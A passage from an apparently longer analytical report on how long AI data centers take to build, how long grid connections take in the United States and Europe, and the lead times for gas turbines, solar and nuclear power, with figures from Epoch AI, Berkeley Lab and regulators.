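| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 2024 | August 2024 | 100,000 processors in 122 days | 131 days from the first visible work |
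| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 1 GW in February 2026 | 1 GW by June 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 1 GW in January 2026 | 1 GW in March 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 1 GW in July 2026 | 1 GW around November 2026 (estimate) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | None yet | First 1.5 GW in 2026 | First phase now due January 2028 |

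Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* repeats the figure of 122 days for Colossus 1, which is close to the satellite record. However, that was the time it took to fill a disused appliance factory with chips. The site then had about 139 megawatts of IT power, roughly a seventh of what Colossus 2 had by mid-2026. During a later expansion, in autumn 2025, its estimated capacity fell by a fifth for about seven weeks while the owner replaced chillers with cooling towers and waited for a new substation.

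Much of the disagreement about build times comes from when the count starts. DataCenterNews reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that the first seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's satellite images show land being cleared there in February 2024, and Epoch estimates that the same buildings were running 16 months later. Cleanview's figure of 12 months for the first two buildings at Abilene, the fastest it has measured, counts from when the walls began to go up. Counting from land clearing adds about four months.

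The end date is just as hard to determine. Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt when satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found that official announcements did not match activity on the ground in two case studies, one of them the Colossus site in Memphis. A data center may not run steadily once it opens. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

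Hyperion has slipped furthest. In 2025 ITPro reported that its first 1.5 gigawatts would come online in 2026. Two buildings had roofs by April 2026, so the 150-day rule would put them in operation by the fall, but Epoch AI uses Meta's later date. Meta first announced a $10 billion project with 4 million square feet of floor space. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the company has since committed more than $50 billion to nearly 10 million square feet. A campus that keeps growing has no fixed completion date, so the most useful figure is when each phase starts running.

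### How fast the largest site grows

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. This estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI reran the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year.

The power record has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Together, the two rates imply that compute per megawatt at the leading site rises about 40% a year. Differences between chips can affect compute per megawatt as much as a year of progress does. New Carlisle, for example, draws more power than Abilene but has about a fifth less compute, because it uses an older generation of Amazon's own chips.

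In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. No other site has overtaken it since, but Colossus 2 has grown from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to almost 1.5 million, and its third building should bring it to 1.8 million in early 2027. The seven-month trend also gives about 1.5 million for December 2026, so the expected pause in the growth of the largest site has not happened yet.

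The power record looks more likely to fall behind. If it kept doubling every ten months from June 2026, the largest site would have more than 4.5 gigawatts of IT power by May 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects about half that for the largest site it knows of, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin. Someone could still build a larger site by then, since Colossus 2 reached nearly a gigawatt of IT power 15 months after clearing began. More efficient chips would make up some of the difference in compute.

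Developers have to plan far ahead of the market because large data centers take years to build and the size of the largest is growing quickly. If the capacity of the largest data center doubles every ten months, it grows almost sixfold in the 25 months New Carlisle needed to reach a gigawatt. A developer who broke ground today on a campus twice the size of the largest, and took equally long to build it, would open it when the largest was almost three times its size.

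### Smaller sites

Most AI data centers are much smaller than a gigawatt. The five largest sites in the database account for 28% of the total 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the other 94 average about 120 megawatts each.

These sites don't seem to take less time to build. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Google's site in Midlothian, Texas, had no capacity in October 2024 and about 56,000 H100-equivalents 18 months later. Google's Kansas City East site also appears in October 2024 and was due to start 22 months later. Its site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had no capacity in September 2024, and its first capacity was due 26 months later. A campus in Sines, Portugal, took at least 17 months to reach 32,000 H100-equivalents.

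These are all minimum times, because work may have begun before the first entry. The list also leaves out many sites where the records begin when the buildings were almost finished, because the short gaps there don't show how long construction took.

Still, the comparison suggests that size isn't the main reason a project takes long. Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts running in under eight months, sooner than some sites a third the size of its first phase. Urgency probably explains part of the difference. Crusoe had thousands of people working around the clock at Abilene, and a company adding its tenth ordinary data center has less reason to pay for that. Google may also have planned some of its sites around a grid connection date, which overtime would not bring forward.

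### What holds projects up

Power equipment is often the last thing to arrive. At Prometheus, Meta put up tents instead of conventional buildings and left out backup diesel generators to save time, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). By August 2026 the 12 northern tents looked finished, but none was running because the gas plants for each group of six weren't ready. One plant was due by the end of November and the other in the third quarter of 2028, so six of the tents could stand idle for almost two years.

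New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, had a milder version of the same problem. Buildings 12 to 16 all had roofs by September 2025, but several backup generators still looked incomplete in February 2026. At Abilene, the gigawatt substation looked nearly done in January 2026 and complete in July. The third and fourth buildings were due in March according to their permits, but Cleanview reports that they were still not online in June, slightly later than Epoch AI's estimate. Satellite images can't show whether the substation, the turbines or the work inside caused the delay.

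Labor is also a constraint, because one campus can absorb a region's workforce. By early 2026, more than 3,700 construction workers were on the Hyperion site, which is in a sparsely populated parish, and Fortune reported plans for 5,000. The expanded project is supposed to support 7,500 construction jobs. Fab builders are also short of workers and need many of the same trades.

Permits and local opposition can stop a project, especially if it depends on its own power plant. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI with 2.45 gigawatts of planned on-site power. Based on satellite images, Cleanview expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, a data center that Nebius is building for Microsoft needs an air permit for 400 megawatts of gas engines, and opponents have repeatedly blocked the permit. If the plant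 can't qualify as a minor source of pollution, the developer will have to apply for a major-source permit, which would take years. Crusoe got its approval in Texas in six days, so a developer's choice of state can matter more than how fast it builds.

Some towns have also turned against data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program, notes that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers and that residents are fighting the campus in Saline Township, Michigan. In April 2026 only the Abilene site was running, and five of the other six were due for completion at the end of 2028. President Trump's July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to speed up their permits for large data centers, but it gives developers little help against a state land office or a village ban.

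Companies also change their plans. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project, so construction went ahead for a different customer. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused the second phase of its campus in January 2025. The forecast for the full site has since moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

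### Are the fast cases typical?

The well-known build times come from a sample that favors fast projects. Epoch AI mostly chooses sites by size, and it adds a planned data center only after construction has started and completion looks likely, so projects that fail at the permit stage are left out. Unfinished sites don't yet have a time to a gigawatt, so the slowest are missing from any average, as they are in VerWey's data on fabs. Hyperion will enter the figures at about three years if its first phase opens on schedule.

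Several of the fastest sites also had a head start that isn't reflected in the dates. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 both began with an existing building, and Abilene already had its substation. SpaceXAI placed the gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana is the best evidence that speed does not depend on such advantages. Amazon cleared open land, used grid power and passed a gigawatt in 25 months. But Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, it repeated a standard building design 18 times, and the 25 months exclude any work it did to secure land and power before February 2024.

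A well-funded developer with its permits and power already arranged can reasonably expect to take 16 months from land clearing to the first running building, and two to two and a half years to reach a gigawatt. Anyone planning from a company's announcement should add several months, since all five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026 were late or fell short.

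## How long does it take to get a grid connection?

A typical American power plant that opened in 2025 had asked for its grid connection more than five years earlier. Data centers go through a separate process, and in the most crowded places utilities have quoted waits of up to seven years. Press reports often give the power plant figure as if it were the wait for a data center. The two processes are related, because the grid needs new plants to supply new data centers, but they are run by different organizations and have different causes of delay.

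### The steps for plants and for data centers

In much of the United States, regional grid operators run the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, for the companies that own it. The largest is PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia and Ohio. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees these operators, though the Texas operator, ERCOT, is regulated mainly by the state.

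A power plant developer starts by filing an interconnection request with the grid operator, or with a utility where there is no regional operator. Engineers model how the plant's output would flow through the network, which equipment it would overload and what the upgrades would cost. These studies end in an interconnection agreement, a contract that fixes the operating terms and each side's share of the costs. The developer then builds the plant while the owner of the lines builds the upgrades. Developers can withdraw at any point, and *Queued Up*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows that most do (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025).

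A data center developer applies to the local utility. The utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the new demand, and the regional operator may also check whether the region has enough generation. The developer then signs a service agreement, usually with a deposit or a promise of minimum payments, and the utility builds what is missing. Power often arrives in steps, as it did at Abilene.

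| | Power plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Regional grid operator, or a utility | Local utility |
| Main question in the studies | Which lines would the plant's output overload? | Can the local grid, and the region's power plants, serve the new demand? |
| Contract | Interconnection agreement | Service agreement |
| The wait ends when | The plant starts commercial operation | The utility energizes the site, often in phases |
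| Main regulator | FERC, or the state in Texas | State regulators for the sale of power, FERC for interstate transmission |

PJM has no queue for data centers. Once a year, its utilities send it a list of the large customers they expect, and PJM uses the list to adjust its demand forecast, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

### How long power plants wait

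Berkeley Lab measures the time from a plant's interconnection request to its commercial operation. The median was 22 months for plants that opened in 2008, 36 months for those that opened in 2015 and 55 months for those that opened in 2024. For 2025 it was over five years, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the lab's 2026 edition.

Much of that time now comes after the studies are finished. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from signing an agreement to opening rose from 11 months for plants built in 2007 to 35 months for those built in 2024, though they had dates for only 1,161 projects. Solar plants in California took longest. Those built since 2018 typically took more than four years after signing, largely because developers were waiting for permits, buyers for their power or new transmission lines, so quicker studies would not have helped them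 much.

Large plants take longer than small ones. Among plants that opened between 2010 and 2024, the median time was 18 months for those under 5 megawatts and 56 months for those of 200 megawatts or more. The second figure is more relevant to AI because a gigawatt data center needs the output of large plants.

Connecting is faster in Texas because ERCOT doesn't make a plant pay for upgrades deeper in the network first. The average time from request to agreement is about 23 months in Texas, compared with 35 months elsewhere for plants that ask for a similar kind of service. Developers can start earlier, but ERCOT orders plants to cut their output when lines are full, so developers may not be able to sell all the power their plants can produce.

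### What the medians leave out

These medians include only plants that opened, so they don't show how likely a new project is to succeed. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn and 12% was still pending. Any pending projects that do open will have taken a long time. A signed agreement doesn't guarantee that a plant will open either, since by the end of 2024 developers had dropped 36% of the agreements they signed between 2000 and 2021.

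Among projects that requested a grid connection between 2000 and 2019, 17% of gas capacity had opened by the end of 2024, compared with 9% of solar and 5% of batteries. The battery figure will probably rise, because many of the battery requests were recent and had little time to finish.

The medians also reflect past conditions. A plant that opened in 2025 after a five-year wait applied around 2020, under rules that most regions have since replaced. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and started again only in 2026, so a developer who applied there in 2023 waited about three years for a study to begin. That time won't be included in the medians until the plant opens, and it may never be, because PJM made developers with requests from 2022 and 2023 apply again as new projects by April 27, 2026. If their waits are measured from the new date, the official figure will be shorter than the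 real wait.

Texas supplied 55% of the plants in the 2024 sample, which has none from New England or the Midwestern grid operator MISO. Since Texas connects plants faster than most regions, 55 months probably understates the wait elsewhere.

Finally, the count includes delays that have nothing to do with the grid. Developers often file a request early to hold a place in line, then look for land, permits and financing. Some of the growth since 2008 may come from developers filing earlier, because a longer line gives them more reason to join it sooner.

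The median wait for a grid connection was 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with Berkeley Lab on its survey. Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) gives a lower estimate of five years for 2025. The difference between the two 2025 figures is almost as large as the improvement in 2026. Six months of data is also easily swayed by which regions happened to finish plants, so the drop is encouraging, but it is too early to call it a trend.

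### Has reform shortened the queue for power plants?

Under the old rules, operators studied requests one at a time in the order they arrived. If a developer withdrew, the cost of the upgrades assigned to its project could fall on the next one in line, and the operator had to redo its studies. The higher cost could then lead another developer to withdraw. Applications were cheap, so developers filed requests for many sites and kept the ones with the best results. Queues grew by 20% to 40% a year between 2019 and 2023, according to Interconnection.fyi.

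Under FERC's Order No. 2023, operators now study projects in groups, called clusters, and give priority to projects that are ready to build. Developers must pay larger deposits and show that they control 90% of the land when they apply. Operators face penalties if they finish studies late.

The American queue for grid connections shrank from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 gigawatts at the end of 2025, still well above the roughly 1,320 gigawatts of capacity at all existing American power plants. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts in 2025, while only about 50 gigawatts of queued capacity began operating.

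Some of the withdrawals had other causes. Interconnection.fyi, in *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*, attributes the late-2025 surge in withdrawals partly to that year's tax law, which cut support for wind and solar. In the first half of 2026, 43 gigawatts left PJM's queue in a single administrative clear-out.

How soon developers give up is better evidence. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. Early withdrawals disrupt other projects' studies less, which was the purpose of the order. In SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, developers withdrew 126 projects when they saw their first study results. Part of the drop in the median may only reflect timing, though, because many of the 2026 withdrawals came from a MISO group that entered the queue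 in 2025 and could not have waited long.

More projects are also reaching the contract stage. By the end of 2025, developers held draft or signed agreements for 536 gigawatts of capacity still in the queue, up from 408 gigawatts a year earlier. The grid operators in California, Texas, the Midwest and the central plains each signed a record amount. If the usual share of these agreements falls through, more than half of the capacity could still be built, but most of it would arrive around 2028 or later, given the 35 months between signing and opening.

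Several operators have added fast-track reviews for plants they consider urgent. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* that PJM will take up to 10 requests a year for two years from plants of at least 250 megawatts that can open within three years. Advanced Energy United, a business association, objects that such programs have mainly helped expensive fuel-burning plants. Consultants at The Brattle Group and Grid Strategies, who wrote the association's progress report, found improvement in most regions but also frequent delays. They want operators to publish more about what happens after developers sign.

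### How long data centers wait

Data center waits are harder to measure, because developers apply to many separate utilities and often keep the details confidential. Most available figures come from utilities or public bodies and describe particular places, usually the worst cases, so they are closer to upper limits than to medians. Several are also a few years old.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Dominion Energy, its main utility, said in 2024 that new sites needing more than 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years to be connected. In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023 because its transmission lines were nearly full. State regulators approved new terms in July 2025, so a developer who arrived just after the freeze waited more than two years before the formal process could begin.

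Waits in parts of Europe are at least as long. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, said in January 2022 that it did not expect to connect more data centers around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025, the Irish regulator opened another route, for data centers that provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. In the Netherlands, nearly 12,000 businesses of all kinds were waiting for a connection in 2025, some of them facing waits until the mid-2030s. London's city government warned in 2022 that housing developers in three western boroughs might have to wait until 2035, partly because data centers had reserved much of the local capacity.

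These dates explain why some builds can be very fast. A company that began arranging its electricity supply around 2020, as the big cloud companies told TSMC they had, could start clearing land in 2024 and open in 2025, while a newcomer in the same county might be told to wait until 2031. Sites that already have a working substation, as Abilene did, are valuable for the same reason.

Developers generally want power much sooner than utilities say they can provide it. Kathryn Burke, who works on power projects at the insurance firm Marsh, told Fortune that data center companies want power within one or two years and predicted that 50% to 60% of projects would not get it in that time (Osmonbekov 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). This is one insurer's judgment, and insurers make money from concern about delays, but it is consistent with the late openings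 among the gigawatt sites.

### Why transmission lines take longest

A site near a strong part of the grid may need only a new substation, and the wait then depends mostly on equipment deliveries. The longest waits occur when nearby transmission lines are full and the utility has to build more. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. That is longer than a gigawatt data center takes to build, and often longer than a fab.

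Transmission lines take longer to build than data centers mainly because of land. A data center occupies one site, and its owner can pick a friendly county, but a transmission line crosses hundreds of properties and often several counties or states, and it needs approval along the whole route. One holdout can force a new route and another round of review. In an extreme case, the developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, began planning in 2006 and started construction in 2023.

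Companies and regulators also disagree over who should pay for new lines. A line usually helps many customers, so each group has a reason to argue that others benefit more. Data centers intensify the dispute because a utility may build a line for one large customer, then have to recover the cost from households if the data center project fails.

Like American fab builders, the country's utilities are out of practice. Rob Gramlich, the president of Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that large expansions in the 1980s and 1990s left utilities with spare capacity, and that demand then barely grew for about 25 years.

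Operators can sometimes postpone building a new line by sending more power through an existing one, for example with sensors that show when cool or windy weather allows a wire to carry more current. FERC has told regional operators to consider such technologies when they study large customers. These technologies help most at sites slightly short of capacity, but they can't supply a gigawatt to a place whose lines were built for a small town.

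### Requests for data centers that may never exist

Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that by June 2026 large customers had asked to connect 438 gigawatts in Texas, almost 90% of it for data centers. The state's peak demand was about 85 gigawatts in the summer of 2023. The requests also far exceed the supply of chips, at more than 25 times the IT power of all the sites in Epoch AI's database.

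ERCOT's official forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT itself says they are wrong because of the flood of data center requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

Developers have good reasons to request more power than they will use. A company that wants one data center but doesn't know which utility will be quickest can apply to several and build wherever it is approved first. Others secure a promise of power and then try to sell the site. Together, these requests overwhelm the engineers who have to study them. TSMC also gets an inflated total when it adds up its customers' forecasts.

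Data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 after it began requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Some of the lost 17 gigawatts may have been real projects that went to a state with easier terms, so the drop is an upper estimate of how much was speculative.

PJM now tries to filter requests before they reach its forecast. Utilities must ask each large customer whether it has applied elsewhere for the same project, and PJM counts near-term demand only if the customer has made a firm commitment, such as a service contract. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center connection request in Texas and threatened to deny grid access to developers who don't disclose their owners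 and finances.

Stricter filters also deter smaller developers that can't tie up cash for years, which regulators have to weigh. The Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed a non-refundable fee in March 2026 and dropped it in September. It also gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The extra time gives genuine projects some room for delays like those at Abilene and Prometheus, but it also helps speculators.

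### The rules for large customers in late 2026

In June 2026, Texas approved a new process in which ERCOT will study requests in batches, similar to FERC's reform for power plants. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero. Studying projects together avoids repeating the work each time a neighboring developer changes its plans, but a well-prepared developer has to wait for the rest of the batch.

Federal rules are less settled. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large customers across the country. FERC instead issued orders to the six regional operators it oversees on June 18, 2026, after preliminarily finding that their existing rules appeared unfair or inadequate for large customers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, suggests defining a large customer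 as a new site with a peak of at least 50 megawatts that connects above 69 kilovolts. The operators had to defend their rules or propose better ones for how they study large customers, who pays for upgrades, and what service they offer to customers who can reduce their demand.

FERC's orders don't apply to the Southeast and much of the West, which have no regional grid operator, although FERC kept open a separate proceeding that could reach those areas, as White & Case explains. States still decide most questions about selling power to a data center. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, expect the results to differ considerably between regions, which will add to the advantage of choosing the right state.

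PJM had drawn up a plan under which it could cut off large customers that didn't bring new generation of their own. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

PJM filed a new proposal on November 16. Under it, PJM would study power plants and large customers together and cut the expected study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Applicants would have to show earlier that they are ready to build. Studying a plant and a data center together makes sense when they are near each other, because the data center uses power that would otherwise have to travel over crowded lines.

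Some customers think the plan would make things worse. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues that a combined queue would slow both new plants and new customers. PJM's record partly supports this worry, because its last overhaul came with a pause of about four years in the review of new plants. In a combined process, a delay for plants could also hold up customers, or a delay for customers could hold up plants.

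PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, so the plan has not yet shortened anyone's wait. Even if it works as intended, it would save one year of study. PJM describes study speed as the part of the wait that its planners can influence. A site that needs a transmission line that takes six years would still have to wait for the line.

### Connecting sooner by using less at peak times

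Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agreed to cut its demand in peak hours could, in principle, connect before anyone built new plants or lines for it. Gramlich told Osmonbekov that some data centers will have to choose between waiting years for full service and accepting a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt.

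In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand this could accommodate. They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 regions covering about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new demand to each region and assumed that these customers would cut back whenever the total would otherwise exceed the region's past seasonal peak.

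As a simplified example, suppose a region has a record peak of 100 gigawatts, and data centers add a constant 5 gigawatts. The total passes 100 only when everyone else uses more than 95. If this happens for 40 hours a year, and the average excess is 1.5 gigawatts, the data centers have to give up 60 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.14% of the 43,800 they would otherwise have used.

The researchers found room for 76 gigawatts of new demand across the country if new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, 98 gigawatts at 0.5% and 126 gigawatts at 1%. At 0.25%, customers would have to cut back in about 85 hours a year, for less than two hours at a time on average, and usually by less than half. The 76 gigawatts is about a tenth of national peak demand and about four times the average demand of the world's AI data centers in 2025.

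On paper, the exchange looks very good for a data center's owner. Losing 0.25% of a year's electricity equals a complete shutdown of 22 hours. If the agreement lets the data center open even one year earlier, the owner gains 8,760 hours of computing.

However, the estimate ignores the limits of the power lines within each region. A region may have enough generation for a new data center while the lines to a particular county are full. The longest waits, such as those in Northern Virginia, come largely from local lines and substations, so the national total doesn't show how many of these projects flexibility would speed up. The estimate also leaves out how quickly power plants can raise their output and how long they take to start. The researchers presented it as a first estimate of the available room, and it is best read as an upper limit.

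Data centers also make it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and autumn because they run almost constantly, Christopher Pilong of the grid operator PJM said at a FERC conference in October 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). Plant owners usually schedule repairs for these months because demand is low. If new data centers fill this gap in demand, the grid could have as little spare capacity on a mild April day with many plants offline as on a hot July afternoon, and comparing demand with past peaks would not reveal the problem.

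It is also uncertain how many data centers can cut back on request. An operator can pause a training run or move some of its work to another region. Answering users' requests to a model is harder to delay, and a company that rents out its chips may have promised customers uninterrupted access. Batteries or backup generators can cover short cuts, although air permits often limit how long diesel generators may run. Data centers also have to reduce their demand in a controlled way. PJM has proposed separate rules to stop them from switching to backup power all at once during a grid disturbance, because suddenly losing so much demand can destabilize the network.

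Regulators have started to put the idea into practice. FERC has allowed SPP to offer large customers a conditional connection, and in its June orders it asked the other operators to develop something similar. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. PJM's November proposal includes an interim service that would let data centers draw power before the grid upgrades they need are finished. FERC rejected an earlier version in October, and a decision due in 2027 will determine whether data centers in Virginia or Ohio can trade flexibility for an earlier start.

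## How long does it take to add power generation, on the grid or on site?

A data center that agrees to cut its demand at peak hours may connect to the grid sooner, but it still needs power plants for the rest of the year. A large gas-fired plant ordered in late 2026 will probably start producing electricity in 2032 or 2033, because turbine makers have already sold most of their output through 2030. Small gas turbines take roughly two to three and a half years, and some AI companies have put them beside their data centers instead of waiting for the grid. New nuclear reactors take the longest. Solar farms can be built quickly, but they need a great deal of land, and batteries, to supply a steady load.

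### Lead times by type of plant

The times in the table run from when the developer commits to the project until the plant delivers power. The stages often overlap, so their lengths don't add up to the total. The gas figures come mostly from manufacturers and analysts in 2026, and the reactor figures from a few American projects.

| Type of plant | Wait for equipment | Permits | Construction | Commitment to power |
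|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle gas | Three to more than five years | 12 to 18 months for a major air permit | About 18 months after the turbine ships | Five to seven years |
| Small gas turbines | 18 to 36 months | Days to years, depending on the state | About six months for the quickest | Two to three and a half years |
| Solar with batteries | Usually under a year | One to several years, with grid studies | 12 to 18 months | Two to five years or more |
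| Restarted reactor | Mainly repairs and fuel | Nearly two years at Palisades | Overlaps with permits | Three to five years |
| New reactor, United States | Overlaps with licensing | Almost four years at Vogtle | 11 to 12 years at Vogtle | 15 to 16 years |

Paperwork for a solar farm usually takes longer than construction, since crews can build a large one in little over a year. A developer that builds only for its own data center can skip the grid studies but then has to store power for the night. A solar farm in a sunny part of the United States produces about a quarter of its rated output on average, so a steady gigawatt requires about 4 gigawatts of panels and at least 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At five to seven acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 20,000 to 28,000 acres, about ten times the initial size of Meta's Hyperion campus. The data center would still need another power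 source during a cloudy week.

Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the construction a new one requires. The Tennessee Valley Authority decided in May 2002 to bring back Unit 1 of its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which had been idle since 1985. The reactor ran again five years later, in May 2007, after about $1.8 billion of work.

The Palisades plant in Michigan shut down in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, soon decided to revive it. Holtec asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the necessary approvals in the autumn of 2023 and received them in July 2025, but missed its target of running the plant by the end of that year. Restarts are hard to schedule because owners learn the condition of old equipment only when they inspect it. At Palisades, part of the work was repairing corroded tubes in the steam generators.

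There are also few reactors left to restart. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Google made a similar deal for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa a year later. Together with Palisades, these plants would supply a little over 2 gigawatts, about enough for two of the largest AI campuses.

The newest American reactors are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The utility applied for a license in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and opened the units in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years later than planned. Chinese builders usually need five to six years from the first concrete, so Vogtle's slow construction reflects the American industry's lack of recent experience more than the nature of reactors. Developers of small reactors hope that factory production will shorten construction. Google's 2024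 agreement with Kairos Power, one of these developers, calls for a first reactor by 2030 and 500 megawatts by 2035, which is too little and too late to affect the current build-out much.

That leaves gas as the main source that a developer can both order in gigawatts and run day and night. A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin rows of blades connected to a generator. A simple-cycle plant does only this. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which raises efficiency from somewhat under 40% to about 60%. Utilities that expect to run a plant for decades tend to choose combined cycle, but developers in a hurry often don't, because the extra equipment takes longer to build.

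### The queue for gas turbines

Customers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines totaling 100.3 gigawatts in 2025, up from 399 turbines and 58.2 gigawatts in 2024, according to Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries puts the 2025 total at 96 gigawatts. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which draws on a database of 44 assembly plants, forecasts that factories' yearly capacity will grow by 35 gigawatts, to 102 gigawatts, by 2030. That implies they can now make about 67 gigawatts a year. Orders in 2025 therefore equaled a year and a half of production, enough to lengthen the queue by about six months.

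Noble puts American turbine orders for 2025 at 43.1 gigawatts, while S&P Global counts 51 gigawatts for heavy-duty turbines alone. Both figures are at least four times the 20-year average of less than 10 gigawatts.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold about two-thirds of the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity. GE Vernova (2026) reported in October that its orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts, up from 62 a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025), and it expects at least 130 by the end of the year. The figures for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi come from their results for the quarter ending in June, as summarized in Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

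| Maker | Orders and reservations | Output and plans | Delivery for new large orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW in September 2026 | 20 GW a year now, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | Mostly 2031 or later |
| Siemens Energy | 95 GW in June 2026, of which 69 GW firm | 15 to 16 GW in fiscal 2026, with large-turbine capacity rising from about 35 units a year to more than 50 by fiscal 2028 | 2030 to 2031 in the United States |
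| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of firm orders for large turbines in June 2026 | At least 30% more by fiscal 2028, and possibly double the 2024 level later | 2030 to 2031, or later in some regions |

The three backlogs total about 250 gigawatts, nearly six years of work at the makers' present capacity. A large part isn't firm, because GE Vernova and Siemens Energy sell slot reservations, in which a customer pays for a place in the production schedule before signing an order. In June, reservations made up 63 of the 116 gigawatts GE Vernova had under contract. Customers are unlikely to give up every reservation, because they have paid for them, but a developer might reserve turbines for several sites and build on only some of them, as developers do with grid connections. Even if every reservation were cancelled, the three makers would still have about three and a half years of work.

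GE Vernova's figures are reasonably consistent. If it ships 5 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2026, 20 in 2027, 24 in 2028, 27 in 2029 and 30 in 2030, it would have delivered 106 of its 122 gigawatts, and the remaining 16 would take up about half of its 2031 output. In July its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that the company was "more than halfway" to selling that year's output (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). This assumes that the company's expansion stays on schedule. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts in the quarter ending in June, though shipments can trail production.

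### Why quoted waits run from three years to more than five

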